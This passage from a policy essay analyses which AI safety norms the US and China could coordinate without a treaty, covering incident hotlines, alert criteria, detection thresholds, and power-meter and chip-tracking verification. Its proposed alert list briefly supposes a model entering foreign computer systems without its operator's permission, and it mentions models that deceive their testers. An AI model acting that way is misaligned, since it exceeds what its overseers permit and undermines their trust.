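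Some of the scientists do have direct access to officials. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who has taken part in the International Dialogues, chairs the committee that wrote China's national AI principles in 2019. Like James Lewis in the cyber talks, he could have carried ideas from the meetings to the government or from the government to the meetings. A memo from him to a ministry, dated after one of the meetings and proposing something the ministry had not considered, would be much stronger evidence than the order of the public statements.

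## Which AI safety norms can be coordinated without a treaty

The alert channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 requires little more than a phone call from each side, while a limit on training would require each to give up a possible lead. Such proposals pose very different problems, although governments and campaigners often discuss them together as "AI safety". For each main proposal, the table shows whether a state would gain by secretly breaking the norm while others kept it, and whether the others could detect it.

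| Norm | Would a state gain by breaking it? | Could others tell? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and test methods | Rarely | Yes, because results would not match | The OECD's definition of an AI system |
| Notifying others of incidents | Sometimes, if the incident is embarrassing or reveals a capability | Only if the effects reach them | The ARF's consultation procedure |
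| Exchange of safety research | A little, by taking more than it gives | Partly | The norm on reporting software flaws |
| Security of model weights | Not by leaving its own exposed, but it could gain by stealing others' | Sometimes, months later | The norm on protecting one's own infrastructure, and for theft the G20 pledge |
| Humans in nuclear decisions | Possibly, in a crisis | Almost never | The 1972 missile freeze |
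| Limits on public release | Yes, commercially | Yes, at once | Separate ballast tanks on oil tankers |
| Limits on training | Yes, a great deal | Probably, at large sites | The Washington naval treaty |

Shared terms and test methods are the easiest norms to coordinate without a treaty. An institute that ignored the agreed method would mostly make its own results harder to interpret, so the remaining disagreement is over whose method to adopt. Developers will favour tests on which their own models do well.

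States have reason to share some safety research but not all of it. Every government gains if foreign developers make fewer dangerous mistakes, so it has reason to share a good method for catching a model that deceives its testers. But a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful as products and as weapons, so each state would like to receive such work while keeping its own secret.

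A government needs no agreement to want its own companies to secure their model weights, and it can gain by comparing methods with others. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two governments planned a protocol of best practices for keeping the strongest models from non-state groups. A promise not to steal each other's weights is much harder to keep. Unpublished weights are trade secrets, so the G20's 2015 clause already covers theft meant to help a country's companies, though not theft meant to help its army. China's record after 2015 gives little reason to expect more from a second promise.

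A norm of keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons looks easy to coordinate because each government has its own reasons to follow it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models played against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and crossing a nuclear threshold usually provoked escalation. A game between language models is weak evidence about real crises, but these results would not encourage commanders to hand nuclear decisions to AI. Compliance with the norm would be harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could distinguish missile types by their neutron emissions. No instrument can detect from outside whether a person or a program made a decision.

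### When to call, and whom

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the American plan to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of it. That was sensible, because a dispute over chips could have delayed the warning system for years. Deciding what should trigger a warning is harder. An official on night duty would struggle to apply the test in Senator Maria Cantwell's October proposal for a similar hotline, which would cover a major AI malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident that threatened either country's security (IANS, 2026, *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*).

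Existing laws are more exact, but most apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that under California's law on frontier models, stolen weights count as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, which the developer would rarely be able to see. They prefer the World Health Organization's approach, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox. Their scheme applies the same rule to a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights and a developer's loss of control. When they tried it on ten real or adapted incidents, it called for international action on five, an alert on two and nothing on three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

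On the same principle, a first US-China list could have three entries:

- A model acting without its operator's permission has entered, or may have entered, a computer system in the other country.
- Someone has copied the weights of a model that can give serious help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.
- A model has given such help to a person whom the authorities cannot find.

A duty officer could apply these criteria without waiting for casualties. The list leaves out slow harms, although some are large. For example, OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If officials used the hotline for ongoing problems like this, it would ring constantly and they would stop answering.

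In the first notice of an AI incident, speed matters more than completeness. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator of an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). A first AI notice could be due within 24 hours and give only the time, the systems affected, the steps under way and a number to call. It should not have to explain the cause, which will probably still be unknown.

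An engineer at a private company will usually be the first to notice an incident, and has to know which office to call. Under the same proposal, developers and the responsible agency would each name a contact, and there would be a 24-hour telephone line. The agency must then reach the right person in the other capital, where several ministries may claim responsibility for the subject. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that weak institutions may be a more immediate constraint on the US-China dialogue than mistrust. The best recipient would be a single office in each government, staffed around the clock, that can reach both a technical team and a military commander. Without one, the military may respond to an intrusion before civilian officials have read the explanation.

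A government may still prefer to stay silent. A warning would reveal to a rival what the model can do and perhaps which software flaw it used, and it could lead to sanctions or lawsuits. If the model belonged to an intelligence service, the government would have to admit that too. Suppose these harms to the government total 2, and that it would suffer a harm of 10 if the victim discovered the intrusion itself and mistook it for an attack. If the victim discovers it with probability *d*, the expected harm from silence is 10*d*, so the government does better by warning the victim when *d* is above 0.2.

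States would therefore mostly use the channel to report incidents that the other side had a fair chance of finding anyway. These warnings are still valuable, because they give the victim information it would otherwise have to guess. States are less likely to report thefts of model weights, since the other country may never notice them. Governments could make states more willing to report by promising not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions, much as investigators of near misses in aviation do not assign blame.

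A binding duty to report would not remove states' reasons for withholding information. The WHO's rules are binding, but *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that states' reports on their own preparedness can be manipulated and that some states refused to share data in past emergencies. Outsiders should therefore judge an AI channel by the information shared through it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on incident reporting and reserves the higher tiers for those whose authorities have received or handled incidents.

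### How good detection would have to be

Suppose A and B agree not to train models above a certain size, with the same payoffs as in the power-grid game. The only penalty for cheating is that the other side finds out and resumes training, which returns both to a payoff of 2. The cheat then loses 2, the same as the penalty in the power-grid game, so A again complies only if the probability *p* that B discovers its secret programme in time is at least one half.

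The threshold for compliance depends on the payoffs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) sets the value of a joint pause at 2.5 for each country, a race at 1.0, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and being left behind at 0.6. If cheating triggers a race with probability *p*, it gives 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, so a country complies if *p* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. This is below one half partly because Gan assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and only 10 per cent if both pause, so a country loses a lot if its cheating triggers a race. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

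Each side also has to detect cheating early enough to respond. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. If it starts a year into the pause, the leader has 8.6 months to detect it and respond, and if it starts after two years, 5.7 months. Inspectors therefore have to work faster over time, which costs more. After about 19 months, the cost exceeds what the countries gain from pausing. If the leader needs two months to restart training, the agreement fails after 11 months. The agreement lasts nearly 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and about 25 if both sides do verified safety research, which makes the pause more valuable.

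Even then, few governments would feel safe. A 32 per cent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. Under Gan's formula, cutting that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most either country would pay for.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, so a state does not come out ahead by cheating alone. It would break an agreement only if it thought the other side was doing so. The last version of the power-grid game had this form, with a lone violator getting 2.5 instead of 4. If A thinks B will comply with probability *q*, A can expect 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from complying and 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from cheating. Complying is better once *q* is above two-thirds, so inspection only has to keep each side reasonably confident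 that the other will comply. However, governments do not yet seem to see the race this way. Lawder reports that Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China.

### What inspectors could see in 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. Most proposals concentrate on known data centres, where the methods are also the most developed.

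During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. A meter outside the operator's control can pick this up. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the work per step defeated the method on five-minute samples, hiding up to 73 per cent of them. With a whole day of readings, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise raised the computing needed by 93 to 267 per cent.

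The power readings came from simulations, so readings from a real data centre may be messier. The daily test also gives a false alarm once in a thousand runs. If inspectors ran it every day at 500 sites, they would get a false alarm about every other day, and each one would need a visit or another check. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

New chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies are involved in making them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential machines. Export controls may provide an early trial of tracking methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster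 than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

Hidden sites are the weak point, and the risk they pose depends on where governments set the limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the arithmetic operations in one training run, one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows the estimated time a hidden site would take to reach each cap, assuming that a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.

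| Hidden site (H100 equivalents) | What might give it away | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Power use of about 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers beside a small building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

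A training ceiling of 10²⁷ operations is fairly easy to police. A state would need about 80,000 chips at one site to break it within a year, and satellites can mostly find sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody has tried to hide them. The ceiling of 10²⁴ that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose for a coalition led by the United States and China is far harder to police, since 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could break it in a month. The argument for a low ceiling is that better methods keep reducing the computing needed for dangerous capabilities.

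Deliberate concealment makes all this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and they estimate that about a million chips worldwide have no traceable owner. The satellite evidence also comes from a single analysis, whose classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A state might also spread one training run over several small sites, which would make the times in the table too optimistic.

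*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, judged that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. By 2026 important parts of the technology were still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that rival governments could both trust to record a cluster's traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a system that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature.

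Limits on research would have to cover more than large training runs, because a team can develop a better algorithm without one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help verify such limits. Secrecy is another difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier work on one family of cryptographic proofs did not conceal the model's design, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

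### What a treaty would add

A treaty creates binding obligations and can set up a governing body and a permanent secretariat to oversee them. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, on the WHO's tobacco treaty, adds that negotiation and ratification lend a norm legitimacy, that governments can cite the treaty in court, and that members can extend it later. They added a protocol on illicit trade in 2012. However, talks may fail or produce something unworkable, and any benefits come late. The illicit trade protocol came into force in 2018, six years after it was added, whereas the pause in Gan's example lasts 19 months.

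The best general evidence on treaties is a review that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the team ended up analysing 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

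Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, were associated with better results; complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. For AI, this suggests that inspections will achieve little unless governments have also decided what happens when inspectors find a violation, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

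The review is a weaker guide to AI than its main finding suggests. It covered only treaties between more than two countries, so it left out the US-Soviet arms agreements that a US-China deal would most resemble. The selection problem applies too, since governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already mean to comply. Some treaties may appear to have had no effect because few researchers had studied them well. The review also did not compare treaties with informal agreements, so it does not show that a forum would have done better.

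Some findings in Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* support the case for dialogue. They report that treaties had larger effects at signing than at ratification or entry into force, and take this as a sign that negotiation itself may change governments. But governments may simply sign when they are about to change anyway. Larger negotiating forums also seemed to produce weaker treaties, which favours talks between the two leading AI powers over a summit of ninety states.

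A detailed treaty also does not guarantee that the parties will keep participating. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, because of its technical requirements and elaborate verification. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a later treaty of the same kind, accusing the United States of not complying.

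The need for binding law therefore depends on the norm. Governments can agree on test methods and alert lists without it. The unratified SALT II limits survived as an informal understanding because each side could watch the other by satellite, and a very high limit on the size of training runs might survive for the same reason. Verifying a low limit would require inspectors to enter private data centres, which a communiqué cannot authorise.

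### How AI differs from cyber security

A limit on training frontier models is easier to check than a ban on hidden code in power grids. Only a few companies currently train these models, and they need huge sites that use a lot of electricity, whereas cyber norms have to restrain many hackers who work in secret with tools that fit on a laptop. This advantage will shrink if smaller training runs come to produce equally dangerous models.

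Governments control their own military hackers but do not own most frontier AI developers. A president who promises a pause therefore needs a law or the companies' consent to carry it out, and an agency learns of an accident only if the developer reports it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

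AI also changes faster than diplomatic texts do. The eleven cyber norms of 2015 still made sense a decade later because they were general. A ceiling on computing power is exact, so it would need regular revision, which requires a standing staff. The OECD's staff let it update its AI principles, while the G20 did not revise its own.

Competition law also limits what companies can do by themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law in the United States and similar rules in the EU, even if their motive is safety. Shared test methods or security advice are easier to defend because they do not limit what anyone sells. The law therefore makes it easier for companies to solve coordination problems together than restraint problems. A legal requirement to stop would reduce this antitrust risk, because each firm would be obeying the government instead of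 making a deal with its rivals.

### What each view advises

Believers in socialisation would keep the same officials and scientists meeting, especially when relations are bad, so that both sides know whom to trust when something goes wrong. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The best objection is that socialisation may be too slow. The ARF took years to win over a few dozen Chinese specialists, and China's leaders built bases on the reefs anyway. An agreement on AI might have to work within months, on a subject that leaders are following closely.

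Sceptics would spend the money on detection and on the ability to respond quickly, and some would look for ways to avoid needing an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions that strong export controls and very strong security for model weights might preserve an American lead without international cooperation. But even good detection cannot make two countries stop racing. In Gan's model, a race remains a stable outcome however much they spend on monitoring, because neither gains by pausing while it expects the other to continue. For both to stop, each must expect the other to stop at the same time, and a public announcement by their leaders is one of the few ways to create that expectation.

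Under the conditional view, states should settle terms, test methods and the alert list now, through the institutes and the US-China dialogue, and leave limits on training until inspectors can check them. However, the easy agreements may do little about the worst dangers, and governments can point to them when critics ask for more. Preparing for inspections at the same time would reduce that risk. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China dialogue for this, but the agenda Bessent described in November did not include inspections (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).
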